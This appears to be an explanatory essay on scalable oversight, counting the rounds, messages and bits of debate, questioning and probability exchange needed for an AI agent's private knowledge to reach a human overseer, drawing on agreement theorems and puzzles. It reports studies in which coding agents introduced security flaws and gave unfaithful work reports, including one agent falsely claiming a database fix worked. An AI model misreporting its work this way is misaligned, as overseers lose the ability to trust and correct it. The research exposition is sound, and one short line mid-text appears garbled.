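# How many rounds of debate, questioning or discussion it takes for private knowledge to reach an overseer

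## What is being counted: rounds, messages, bits and things read

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI models working for them, can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Much of it is a communication problem, because the system knows something its overseer needs to know and the two can exchange only a limited number of words. Economists and computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, asking how long two people with different evidence must talk before they agree, and how much two machines must send each other to compute something that neither could compute alone. Their answers count different things, including rounds, messages and bits.

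Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a software developer, has written a parser that reads past the end of its memory buffer when given a specially crafted input. The agent can tell the flaw is there, but the developer, or the cheaper model she uses to review code, can't see it by looking and has to find out from the agent.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested something close to this. They had five recent models fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects, then asked the agents to review the attempts that contained a known memory-safety flaw. On average, the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. One more question was therefore often enough to bring out the flaw, though the agents may not have known about it while writing, since the request for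 a review may itself have led them to it. When the researchers asked a different question, why the agent had written the code that way, it answered in 76.5% of cases that it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

An agent's unprompted account is less reliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 of agents' reports to developers about their work and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. In another conversation they examined, an agent said its fix ensured the database tables existed. The developer restarted the server, saw the same errors and objected. The agent only then discovered that its routine was discarding every database command it was supposed to run.

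The agent in these cases is the informed party and the developer is the overseer. A protocol is the set of rules for who speaks when, what they may say and when they stop. In one simple protocol, the developer asks one question, the agent answers, and the developer decides whether to ship. A prior is the probability a reasoner gives to something before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. For example, the developer might put the chance of a flaw at 30% before asking and at 80% after the agent mentions an unchecked array index. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A failed test is common knowledge if the whole team is watching it together on one screen, but not if each member gets the result in a private message.

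*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own inner judgment at the time of reporting, in a setting that calls for faithful communication. An agent that wrongly judges its parser safe and reports it as safe has no such bug, but it isn't an informed party either, because it doesn't know the parser is unsafe. Questioning can't reveal knowledge the agent lacks, though a good question may prompt it to check the parser again.

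### Four families of protocol

In an exchange of estimates, two parties take turns stating the probability they give to some claim, and each revises after hearing the other. Both must report honestly and start from the same prior. Under the same conditions, by Aumann's theorem, they cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

In public-announcement puzzles, everyone hears the same true statement at once, and each party then shows, round by round, whether it can now work out the answer. These puzzles assume that everyone is truthful and reasons without error, so even "I still don't know" carries information.

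In questioning, the overseer chooses the topic and asks the informed party questions one at a time or in a batch. The theory mostly assumes the answerer tells the truth or makes only random errors, but an overseer of a real AI system can't count on that.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two informed parties argue against each other before a weaker judge, who gives the verdict. Each debater tries to win, and nobody has to assume that either is honest. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

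### Four costs

A message is one communication from one party, of any length. In a debate, one speech by one debater is usually called a turn, so a solution followed by a critique makes two turns. A round is one cycle in which every party due to speak speaks once, so the developer's question and the agent's answer are two messages and one round. Bits measure length. A bare "yes" takes one bit, and a ten-page explanation, at eight bits a character, takes a couple of hundred thousand. A query is one item, often a single bit, that the judge reads or checks in the transcript or the evidence.

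Each round adds a wait while somebody comes back and replies. An AI system can write ten pages quickly, but a developer takes much longer to read them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts only the bits that the judge inspects. A million-bit debate therefore counts as 24 bits if the judge can settle it by inspecting only those 24.

The same conversation can look short or long depending on what is counted. Yang and colleagues studied cases where developers challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent admitted the problem. Dealing with the problem after that, including repairs, took 4.3 more user turns on average, or about four rounds. Over the same period, the agents produced an average of 36.7 responses and made 35.2 tool calls. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much of this the developers read.

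The word "round" causes the most trouble, because authors use it for different things:

- Irving and colleagues call it a "two round debate" when Alice names a holiday destination and Bob answers with a better one. By the definition above that is two turns and one round.
- Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare a solution judged alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal. They describe the step from the second format to the third as an additional debate round, though it adds a single turn.
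- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have both debaters speak at the same moment, neither seeing the other's speech. Each of their speech rounds holds two turns and is a full round, but no one can reply to anything until the next.
- Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, follow the custom of communication complexity, the field that studies how much separated parties must send each other, and start a new round whenever the speaker changes. Two of their rounds make one question and one answer, so their figures need halving.

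*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses "query" in a second sense, to mean a request for human judgment on a particular question. One such query might take a person an afternoon to answer, so it would make no sense to compare a count of them with a count of bits read.

### Ten answers, in ten rounds or in one

Suppose the program has 1,024 functions and the agent knows which one contains the flaw. The developer may ask only yes-or-no questions, and the agent answers truthfully. She asks whether the flaw is in the first 512 functions, then whether it is in the first half of whichever block remains, and so on. Each answer halves the candidates, and after ten answers one function is left. Nine answers would not be enough, because they have only 512 possible combinations and there are 1,024 functions.

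Asked like that, the ten questions take ten rounds, but the developer can also ask them all in one. She numbers the functions from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. Then she sends one message asking, for each of the ten digits, whether that digit of the faulty function's number is a 1. No question depends on the answer to another, so the agent can send back all ten bits together. *The power of adaptivity in source identification with time queries* (Lecomte, Ódor and Thiran, 2020) uses this trick to show that when the questioner may ask about any set of possibilities and the answers are reliable, seeing earlier answers before choosing the next question does not reduce the number of questions needed. Questions chosen in light of earlier answers are called adaptive, and questions fixed beforehand are called non-adaptive. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20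 Questions Problem* (2019) points out that non-adaptive questions have the practical advantage that one can ask them all in parallel.

The saving disappears once the questions are restricted. Suppose the developer wants to know which of 1,024 successive versions of the program first had the flaw, and she can only test one version at a time. Each test shows whether the flaw came in by that version or later. She still needs ten tests if she works adaptively, but 1,023 if she must choose them all in advance. That is one for every boundary between neighbouring versions, because if she skips a boundary she can't tell which of the two versions beside it introduced the flaw. Lecomte and colleagues describe the general case, in which adaptivity reduces the number of left-or-right questions from about n to the base-2 logarithm of n.

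An extra message can also save bits. Suppose the agent has run 1,024 tests, and only the developer knows which one covers the payment code. If only the agent may speak, it has to send all 1,024 results to be sure of including the one she needs. If she speaks first, she can name the test in ten bits and the agent can answer in one. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) treat this as a standard example of the gap between one-way and two-way communication. So a protocol that is best on number of messages may be poor on number of bits, or the reverse.

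### What the overseer has at the end

Two protocols with the same number of rounds may leave the overseer in quite different positions. A bound on rounds may guarantee that the parties agree, that the overseer decides correctly, or that all relevant information is revealed.

Agreement is the weakest of these. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asks how long it takes a set of agents to agree about some quantity, and says that whether their estimates match external reality is irrelevant to the question. He notes that two agents who both ignored their evidence and answered "one half" would agree without exchanging any messages. His protocols rule that out by requiring the agents to reason properly from the information they have, but the target is still a shared estimate.

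Work on debate aims for the judge to reach the right verdict however the dishonest debater plays, but she may learn little else. For example, the developer could learn that the parser is unsafe to ship but not which line to fix. With full disclosure, she would also learn the line, the input that triggers the flaw and anything else relevant that the agent knew.

With a truthful agent, learning whether any of the 1,024 functions has a flaw takes one yes-or-no answer, and learning which one takes ten more. How much the overseer needs to know depends on what she has to do. Private knowledge has surfaced when she can act as well as if she held it herself, and agreement alone does not count. If she only has to decide whether to ship, the answer "unsafe" is enough, but she needs more than that to write the repair.

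### Bounds, and the cases they cover

An upper bound means that some protocol can do the job with a given number of rounds, messages, bits or things read, and producing that protocol proves the bound. A lower bound means that no protocol can do it with fewer. Lower bounds are harder to prove because the argument has to cover every protocol, including ones that nobody has thought of. In the example of the 1,024 functions, both bounds are ten. Halving gives the upper bound, and counting the possible sets of answers gives the lower. Some lower bounds apply only to one named protocol, so a different protocol may still need fewer.

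Theorists usually state bounds as rates of growth. O(·) means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor", and Ω(·) means "grows at least as fast as, up to a constant factor". Finding one function among n by unrestricted questions takes both O(log n) and Ω(log n) answers, so doubling the program to 2,048 functions adds one question. The batch of version tests is Ω(n), and doubling the number of versions doubles the batch. O(1) describes a quantity that stays below a fixed limit however large the problem gets. The notation omits the constant factor, which can matter more than the rate. A protocol that needs 1,000 log n rounds is O(log n), but someone with time for five questions can't use it.

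Most of these bounds concern the worst case. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) gives the usual definitions, which measure a protocol by the number of bits it uses on the least favourable input. The complexity of a problem is the smallest such number among the protocols that solve it. The typical case can be quite different. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the program has no flaw, and otherwise the flaw is equally likely to be in any of 1,023 functions, which again makes 1,024 possibilities. If the developer first asks whether there is a flaw, half the time she is finished after one answer, and the rest of the time she may need eleven. The worst case rises from ten answers to eleven, but her average falls to about six. The average can't be lower than the entropy of the distribution, a measure of her initial uncertainty, which here is also about six. *Twenty (simple)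 questions* (2016) describes this limit as a basic result of information theory.

Measurements on real systems are nearly always of the typical case, and the average can mislead there too. Yang and colleagues report a mean of 4.3 further user turns, but the median is three and the 90th percentile is nine, so a few long exchanges pull the mean up. In all of their cases, a developer noticed something wrong and the agent eventually admitted it. The average therefore omits false claims that never surfaced because no one challenged them.

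## Common knowledge and rounds in which nothing seems to change

Among perfect reasoners, an answer can carry new information even when it repeats the previous one. An overseer who hears the same answer twice will usually stop asking, and so may miss that information. A round is silent if every announced answer in it is the same as in the round before. The best-known example of informative silent rounds is the muddy children puzzle, which van Ditmarsch (2026), in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, traces to a parlour game with burnt cork, described in an 1823 footnote to Rabelais.

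### The muddy children

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use a version with a father and his children. Some number k of the children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except her own. The father tells them all that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that she herself is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer simultaneously, and all of this is common knowledge. Each round consists of one question and the answers to it. A first round of noes also counts as silent, because nobody had claimed to know anything before it.

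If there is one muddy child, she sees only clean faces. Somebody is muddy, so it must be her, and she says yes in round 1.

If two are muddy, Ann and Bob, each sees one muddy face and says no in round 1. Ann then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. He said no, so she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way from her answer, and both say yes in round 2.

Now add Cath, also muddy. Ann supposes that she is clean. Then Bob and Cath would be the only muddy ones, and by the previous case they would both say yes in round 2. They say no, so Ann concludes that she is muddy. Bob and Cath reason the same way, and all three say yes in round 3.

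The general proof is by induction. Suppose that whenever there are k muddy children, everyone says no until round k, when the muddy ones say yes. Now take a group with k + 1 muddy children. Each muddy child sees k muddy faces, so the total is k if she is clean and k + 1 if she isn't. Everyone would say no through the first k − 1 rounds in either case, so in round k she still can't tell and says no. So do all the others. But if the total had been k, the k muddy children would have said yes in round k. Since nobody did, the total must be k + 1, and all the muddy children say yes in round k + 1. So k muddy children say yes in round k, after k − 1 rounds in which everyone says no. Van Ditmarsch adds that if the father asks whether the children know their state either way, the clean children can answer one round later.

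If the father asks his questions but leaves out the opening statement, no number of rounds will lead a muddy child to say yes. This is true even when k is at least 2 and every child can already see mud on somebody. Halpern and Moses prove the result by induction as well. With no muddy children, nobody ever says yes, since nobody can prove a falsehood. Now suppose nobody ever says yes when there are k muddy children, and consider a muddy child in a group with k + 1. She sees k muddy faces and has heard only noes. A clean child in a group with k muddy children sees and hears exactly the same, so the two must give the same answer. The clean child can't truthfully say yes, so the muddy child says no too.

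The father's statement adds to what the children know about each other's knowledge. When only Ann and Bob are muddy, both know that somebody is muddy, but Ann doesn't know that Bob knows it, because she may be clean, and then Bob would see no mud. With k muddy children, "everyone knows that everyone knows that…somebody is muddy" is true with k − 1 repetitions of "everyone knows" but not with k, and the children need all k. The father's statement provides the missing level and every level above it, because each child hears it and sees the others hearing it. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

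### What a silent round tells the children

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) describes the puzzle with a hundred muddy children, who all stand up together after 99 silent rounds. After the first silent round, it is common knowledge that at least two children are muddy, because a single muddy child would have stood up. After the second, it is common knowledge that at least three are, and so on up to a hundred.

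With three children, there are eight possible combinations of muddy and clean. The father's statement rules out the one with no muddy children. The first round in which no child claims to know rules out the three combinations with one muddy child, and the second such round rules out the three with two, leaving only the combination in which all three are muddy. *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle (work in progress)* (2023) draws this as a graph in which each such round removes another layer.

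Each of Aaronson's hundred children can see 99 muddy faces, so she knows beforehand that the first 98 rounds will be silent, and she learns nothing about anyone's forehead from them. Round 99 is the first whose outcome she can't predict. The earlier rounds are still necessary because they change what she knows about what the others know about what the others know, and her final conclusion depends on that whole chain.

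The puzzle takes so many rounds because the children may only say yes or no. If each child could say how many muddy faces she sees, one round would be enough, and the father's announcement would be unnecessary. Ann could work out whether she is muddy by taking Bob's count, adding one if Bob is muddy, and comparing the total with the number she sees. In a group of a hundred, each child's count takes seven bits to communicate, while a yes or no takes one.

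### The same disagreement, round after round

Two people exchanging probabilities can go many rounds without visible change in much the same way. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied such exchanges between two reasoners who share a prior but have different evidence. If the evidence can take only finitely many forms, the two always end in agreement. Aaronson explains that as long as they differ, someone's statement must rule out a possibility that the other had left open, and there are only finitely many to rule out. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that for any n, there is a case in which both repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

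In a case with n = 3, a program has crashed, and there are nine equally likely causes, numbered 1 to 9. Causes 1, 5 and 9 are security flaws and the rest are harmless. From reading the code, the coding agent can tell whether the cause is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. From the server logs, the developer can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Economists call each of these divisions a partition. Both partitions are common knowledge, but neither party is told which group the other's evidence points to. The true cause is number 1. The two take turns stating the probability that the cause is a security flaw.

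| Turn | Speaker | Stated probability | Causes this rules out | Causes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | 1/3 | none | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | Developer | 1/4 | 9 | 1 to 8 |
| 3 | Agent | 1/3 | 7, 8 | 1 to 6 |
| 4 | Developer | 1/4 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | Agent | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 6 | Developer | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

The developer learns nothing from the agent's first statement, because each of the agent's three groups contains exactly one flaw and it would have said 1/3 regardless. Her reply of 1/4 rules out 9, because she would have known if that were the cause and would have said 1. With 9 ruled out, an agent whose evidence pointed to {7, 8, 9} would now say 0, so when the agent repeats 1/3, it rules out 7 and 8. If the developer's group were {5, 6, 7, 8}, she would now be down to {5, 6} and would say 1/2. She repeats 1/4, which rules out 5 and 6. The agent's third 1/3 rules out 4,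 because an agent left with only that cause would have said 0. The developer is left with {1, 2, 3} and moves to 1/3.

These six turns make three rounds. The second is silent, and anyone who heard only the numbers would think that neither party was listening.

The same construction works for any n of 2 or more. There are n² causes. The agent's groups have n causes each, and the developer's have n + 1, except for her last group, which has one. The first cause in each of the developer's groups is the flaw. The agent says 1/n and the developer says 1/(n + 1) for n − 1 rounds, and they agree in round n. As n grows, the stalemate gets longer and the gap between their answers gets smaller.

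### Why one exact exchange usually settles it

Stalemates like this one also require a very particular prior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that if the prior is drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 the two reasoners reach in a single step the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. The chance of drawing a prior that produces a stalemate is therefore zero.

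If the example is changed slightly so that cause 1 is a tenth of a percent likelier than before and cause 9 a tenth of a percent less likely, the agent's three groups no longer give the same probability. They give 33.36%, 33.33% and 33.31%. When the agent opens with 33.36%, the developer can work out that its group is {1, 2, 3}. She then says 33.36% herself, and they finish in one round.

An exact real number has endlessly many digits, and the evidence can take only finitely many forms, so each form can have its own number. Two forms share a number only if the prior satisfies a particular equation, and a randomly drawn prior has zero probability of doing so. The listener can therefore use the number to identify everything the speaker has seen.

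This stops working once the speakers round their estimates. To the nearest whole percent, all three of the agent's estimates are 33%, so the conversation takes six turns again. The problem is worse in the muddy children puzzle, because a yes-or-no answer has no room for extra digits, whatever the prior.

For an overseer, I'd put little weight on the one-step result, because it assumes too much about her. → 

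The developer would have to know the agent's prior to several decimal places and work out what estimate the agent would have given for each piece of evidence it might hold. And if the agent rounds its estimates to the nearest 5%, it can report only 21 different values, however much it knows.

### What a transcript of estimates can prove

Rational people can repeat themselves for any number of rounds, and *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any other finite conversation between them is possible too. For any finite list of probabilities stated alternately by two speakers, some common prior and pair of partitions would lead two perfectly rational people to produce exactly that list and agree at its last entry. The one exception is that if a speaker says 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, because certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

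The construction works backwards from the last probability on the list, where both speakers have the same evidence and so agree. If the agent has to say 1/4 just before that, the construction adds two possibilities to each of the agent's groups, one where the claim is true and one where it is false, weighted so that every group gives 1/4. The agent then says 1/4 whatever it has seen, so the developer learns nothing from the statement. The developer would recognise any of the added possibilities immediately and say 0 or 1. When she says something else, the agent can rule out the additions, and the original conversation continues. Repeating this step adds as many statements to the beginning as one likes.

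In one of their examples, the speakers agree on 1/4 for four turns and then both move to 3/4. In another, the first speaker says 3/4 and the second says 1/4, twice each, before the second moves to 3/4. Stalemates over wide gaps are therefore possible, but the prior in that example gives only about a 1.1% chance to the situation that produces this one and puts nearly all its weight on the added possibilities. The theorem also covers an expert who never changes his estimate while his listener's keeps changing, which is perhaps the case most like oversight. Wide gaps usually close fast, however. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recounts Aaronson's result that people who keep exchanging estimates quickly reach near-agreement.

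Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2021), in *Monologues, Dialogues, and Common Priors*, nevertheless offer a test that can show, from the stated estimates alone, that two speakers did not start from the same prior. In their version, both speak at once in each of infinitely many rounds. The test adds up the gaps between their two estimates across all rounds, and if the total is infinite, there was no common prior. It assumes that the estimates stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and that the speakers' priors gave the whole course of the evidence a probability above zero.

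Two people with the same prior differ only in what they have seen, so someone who listened to the agent in odd rounds and the developer in even rounds should hear a sequence of estimates that could have come from one reasoner gradually learning. Under the stated assumptions, one reasoner's estimate moves only a finite distance in total. If the gaps add up to infinity, the alternating sequence moves infinitely far, and no single reasoner could have produced it.

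A disagreement can fail the test even if it shrinks to zero. In one of their examples, from the second round on, one speaker says 1/2, 5/12, 5/12 and drifts down from there, while the other says 1/6, 1/6, 13/60 and drifts up. Both approach about 0.31. The gaps between them are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, which shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, so the pair fails. If each gap were half the previous one, the sum would be finite and the pair would pass.

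The two papers are compatible because one is about finite conversations and the other is about infinite ones. Finitely many gaps always have a finite total, so no conversation that has ended can fail the test. Di Tillio and colleagues also say that any finite part of a dialogue is consistent with a common prior. Passing the test proves little about whether people share a prior, since people with different priors can produce the same numbers.

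This is a problem for an overseer because the prior matters a great deal. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives an example with different priors in which one trader values a security at 1/3, the other values it at −1/3, and neither ever has a reason to change their valuation. An overseer couldn't tell such a pair from one that was about to agree by looking at a finite record of their estimates, so she would have to ask for their reasons.

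### Confirmations that are never enough

The muddy children need k levels of "everyone knows", and their father provides them all at once. Some tasks need every level, and no exchange of confirmations over an unreliable channel can provide them all. Halpern and Moses discuss two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a plan and General B sends back a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge.

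No number of delivered messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some number were. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must be ready to attack even if it doesn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message and leaves a joint attack with none, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the plan.

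Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned a closely related problem into a game with payoffs. Two players each choose A or B. In the usual state of the world they do well if both choose A, and in a rarer state they do well if both choose B. A player who chooses B alone loses more than coordination would have earned. Only the first player learns the state. If it is the rare one, her computer emails the second player's computer, and the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message is lost. Each message has a small chance of being lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent.

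In the usual state no message goes out and the first player chooses A. A second player who has received nothing will think the usual state is more likely, and will also choose A. Now suppose the first player's computer sent one message and got no reply. Either the message or the reply was lost, and it is slightly more likely to have been the message, since a reply can only be lost if the message arrived. So the second player has probably received nothing and will choose A, which makes B too risky for the first player. The same reasoning then applies to a second player whose computer sent one reply and heard no more, and so on for every possible number of messages. After a hundred confirmations both players know that the state is the rare one, and know that the other knows, through a great many levels, but they still choose A. If the state were common knowledge, they could both safely choose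 B.

Exchanges of estimates don't fail in this way. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that if two people each approximately know the other's estimate in the long run, their estimates end up approximately equal. A developer who only wants her estimate to be close to the agent's therefore doesn't need full common knowledge.

### Dialogues longer than any finite number of rounds

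The theorem that rational dialogues end assumes finitely many possibilities. With infinitely many, a dialogue can go through every finite round without any visible change. *Finite and Infinite Dialogues* describes a game in which somebody picks a positive whole number, uses a fixed rule to get a second number from it, and writes one on Ann's forehead and the other on Bob's. The rule turns every power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on) into 1, adds two to any odd number, and subtracts two from any other even number. Each player sees only the other's forehead. They take turns, Ann first, saying whether they know their own number.

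Suppose Ann has 1 and Bob has 3. Bob sees the 1, so his own number must be 3 or some power of two. If it were 2, Ann would have known hers immediately, so her first "I don't know" rules out 2. Her second rules out 4, her third 8 and her fifth 16, and each further power takes about twice as long as the one before. After any finite number of rounds, infinitely many powers remain. Bob can be certain that his number is 3 only after all the finite stages. Mathematicians call the first stage after those ω, and Bob learns his number at stage ω + 1.

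Crescenzi (2022), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, gives a three-person example that lasts until stage ω·2 + 2, which means two infinite runs of rounds in which no one names the answer, followed by a few more rounds. It takes this long because each participant may only name the answer or admit to not knowing it. They could have finished almost at once by disclosing everything they knew. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) proves that repeating an announcement always leads to a stage, possibly a transfinite one, after which nothing more changes. The participants may still not know the answer at that stage. The muddy children, for example, are at such a stage from the start if their father makes no statement.

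Bob needs an infinite conversation only if he insists on certainty. Suppose the first number is n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and a player may at any turn risk $1,000 to win $1 by naming his or her own number. *Finite and Infinite Dialogues* proves that some player will then have good reason to bet after finitely many rounds. By round nine at the latest, Bob has ruled out 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The chance that his number is anything other than 3 is then about 0.06%, low enough for the bet to make money on average.

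## How fast two honest reasoners reach agreement

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if their evidence is completely different and neither knows what the other has seen.

Common knowledge requires more than both parties knowing the same thing. In the example with nine possible causes of a crash, the agent could tell from its own evidence that the developer would say 1/4, and she could tell from hers that it would say 1/3. Both knew both numbers before either spoke, and they still disagreed. Her 1/4 was not common knowledge, because a chain of "she may think that it may think" eventually reaches cause 9, where she would say 1.

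The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that the agent says a and the developer says b. The states that such a chain can reach from the true one form a set made up of whole groups from the agent's partition. The claim has probability a in each of these groups, so it has probability a in the whole set. The set is also made up of whole groups from the developer's partition, so by the same reasoning the claim has probability b in the whole set. Therefore, a and b must be equal.

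Aumann's theorem does not give the number of messages needed to reach agreement. Aaronson proved that the conversation can be short, though he had at first suspected that it might have to be absurdly long, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing.

### Agreement within 1/(δε²) messages

In the standard exchange, the two parties take turns stating their current estimates. Aaronson proved that they reach (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages, meaning that their estimates are then within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound doesn't depend on how much evidence the agent has, such as how many lines of code it has read.

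With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages, or 500 rounds. With ε = δ = 0.25, it is 64 messages, or 32 rounds, which would take about an hour at one message a minute. Halving ε multiplies the bound by four, and halving δ doubles it. The looser standard is still useful. Aaronson imagines that any two people could talk for an hour about whether sea levels will rise 30 centimetres by 2100, and bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4. He thinks the world would then be remarkably different.

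The proof tracks a party's expected squared estimate, which is the square of its estimate in each possible state, averaged using the prior. This value rises as the party gets more information. If there is a 50% chance of a flaw, someone with no evidence always estimates 0.5, so the value is 0.25. Someone who knows whether the flaw exists estimates 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the value is 0.5.

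1. Suppose the agent says 80%. Among all the states in which it would say that, the claim is true in 80% by weight. The developer divides these states further using her own evidence, and might say 90% in half of them and 70% in the other half. However she divides them, her new estimates must average 80%.
2. The squares of 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.65, which is 0.64, the square of 0.8, plus 0.01, the square of the gap. This is true in general. The listener's expected squared estimate exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between them.
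3. If they haven't reached (ε, δ)-agreement, the gap is more than ε with probability more than δ, so the average squared gap is more than δε².
4. The developer now speaks and the agent listens, and the same thing happens again. Every message sent while disagreement persists therefore raises the expected squared estimate by more than δε². It can't exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

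The same argument gives a better bound than the one Aaronson states. If the prior probability is p, the expected squared estimate starts at p² or higher. It never exceeds p, because the square of a number between 0 and 1 is no larger than the number. The total rise is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. This reduces the 1,000 messages to 250 and the 64 to 16.

Step 1 also shows how much these reasoners differ from ordinary people, few of whom enter an argument expecting the other person's next estimate to equal their own on average. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice tells him her estimate is 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, since he might have evidence that puts him above or below her figure.

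The bound's probability of agreement, 1 − δ, comes from the shared prior, so it is the chance of agreement as the two would judge it before they start. In an unlucky state they may take far longer. The long stalemates in the previous section are possible for this reason, or because the two differ by less than ε. Aaronson stops counting the first time the two agree. They may disagree again later, which is a problem for any test with a preset stopping point. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that lasting agreement can take much longer.

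### Shorter messages

An exact estimate can have infinitely many digits, so a few messages might contain many bits. Aaronson rules this out with a protocol in which each message takes two bits. Both parties imagine an observer, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. They can both calculate his estimate because they know everything he knows. The speaker says "high" if her own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

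The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), but the proven constant is 3,072. At ε = δ = 0.25 that allows 196,608 messages, too many for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant, and another of his protocols suggests that short messages don't require so many rounds. In that protocol, each party rounds its estimate and adds a little random noise before stating it. The protocol needs at most 2/(δε²) messages, so at ε = δ = 0.25 the two parties finish within 128 messages of 11 bits each.

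The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for all protocols is much smaller. In his example, the agent and the developer each hold a random number and want to estimate the average of the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Neither can get within ε without learning the other's number to about that precision, so each must send on the order of log(1/ε) bits. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, his proof shows that each side must send at least eight bits, while the upper bound for the standard exchange is ten million messages. He left open whether any case needs as many as 1/ε bits under every protocol.

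### Two noisy messages in place of two thousand

The standard exchange can be slow even when a quick alternative exists. Aaronson constructs a case in which the agent holds n random signs, x₁ to xₙ, each +1 or −1, and the developer holds another n, y₁ to yₙ. The quantity they want to estimate is

1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. At the start, the agent can evaluate only the first term, so its estimate reveals x₁. The developer can then evaluate x₁y₁, which moves her estimate by 2ε and reveals y₁ when she states it. Now the agent can evaluate y₁x₂, and so on. Every message settles one disagreement and creates another of about the same size, until all 2n signs are out.

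The argument works only if the estimates stay well away from 0 and 1, which limits n. The exchange then takes on the order of (1/ε²)/log(1/ε) messages, or about 1,900 at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.5. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives an n below 1. So the example shows that the 1/ε² growth is real, but gives no reason to expect a long exchange at the tolerances an overseer would probably use.

The alternative needs two messages. At δ = 0.5, the agent sends its first dozen signs in one message, but replaces some of them with coin flips. The first sign is nearly always genuine, later ones are less and less reliable, and the last is always a coin flip. The developer does the same with hers. Neither message depends on the other, so this takes one round and about 24 bits.

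The noise reduces the disagreement left when the conversation stops. If they exchanged a dozen clear signs and then stopped, the last sign would leave them 2ε apart. If the signal fades instead, they are left with a dozen much smaller disagreements of about ε/6 each, in random directions, which mostly cancel. At ε = 0.001, each has also left more than 900 signs unshared, so their agreed estimate may be poor.

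### More than two parties

When N parties can each speak only to certain others, Aaronson bounds the number of messages they need to reach agreement at order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one party to another. His protocol repeatedly passes estimates from one party out to all the rest and back. Ten reviewers in a chain, each talking only to their neighbours, have d = 9, so the bound is 81 times as large as if all ten could talk directly. The bound applies to each pair taken separately. To make it probable that every pair agrees at once, he replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by another 100 for ten reviewers.

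### Without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) lets each party have its own prior. N parties have to agree on M quantities (tasks), each of which depends on which of D states the world is in. They exchange estimates until their beliefs could all have come from some common prior, adopt that prior, and then continue as in Aaronson's exchange. This takes at most O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

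The first term covers the messages needed to find a common prior. It may take on the order of N messages before anyone rules anything out, and each of the N parties can subdivide D states at most D − 1 times. Multiplying these gives N²D for each task. With two parties and one task, that is 4D messages, leaving out the constant factor.

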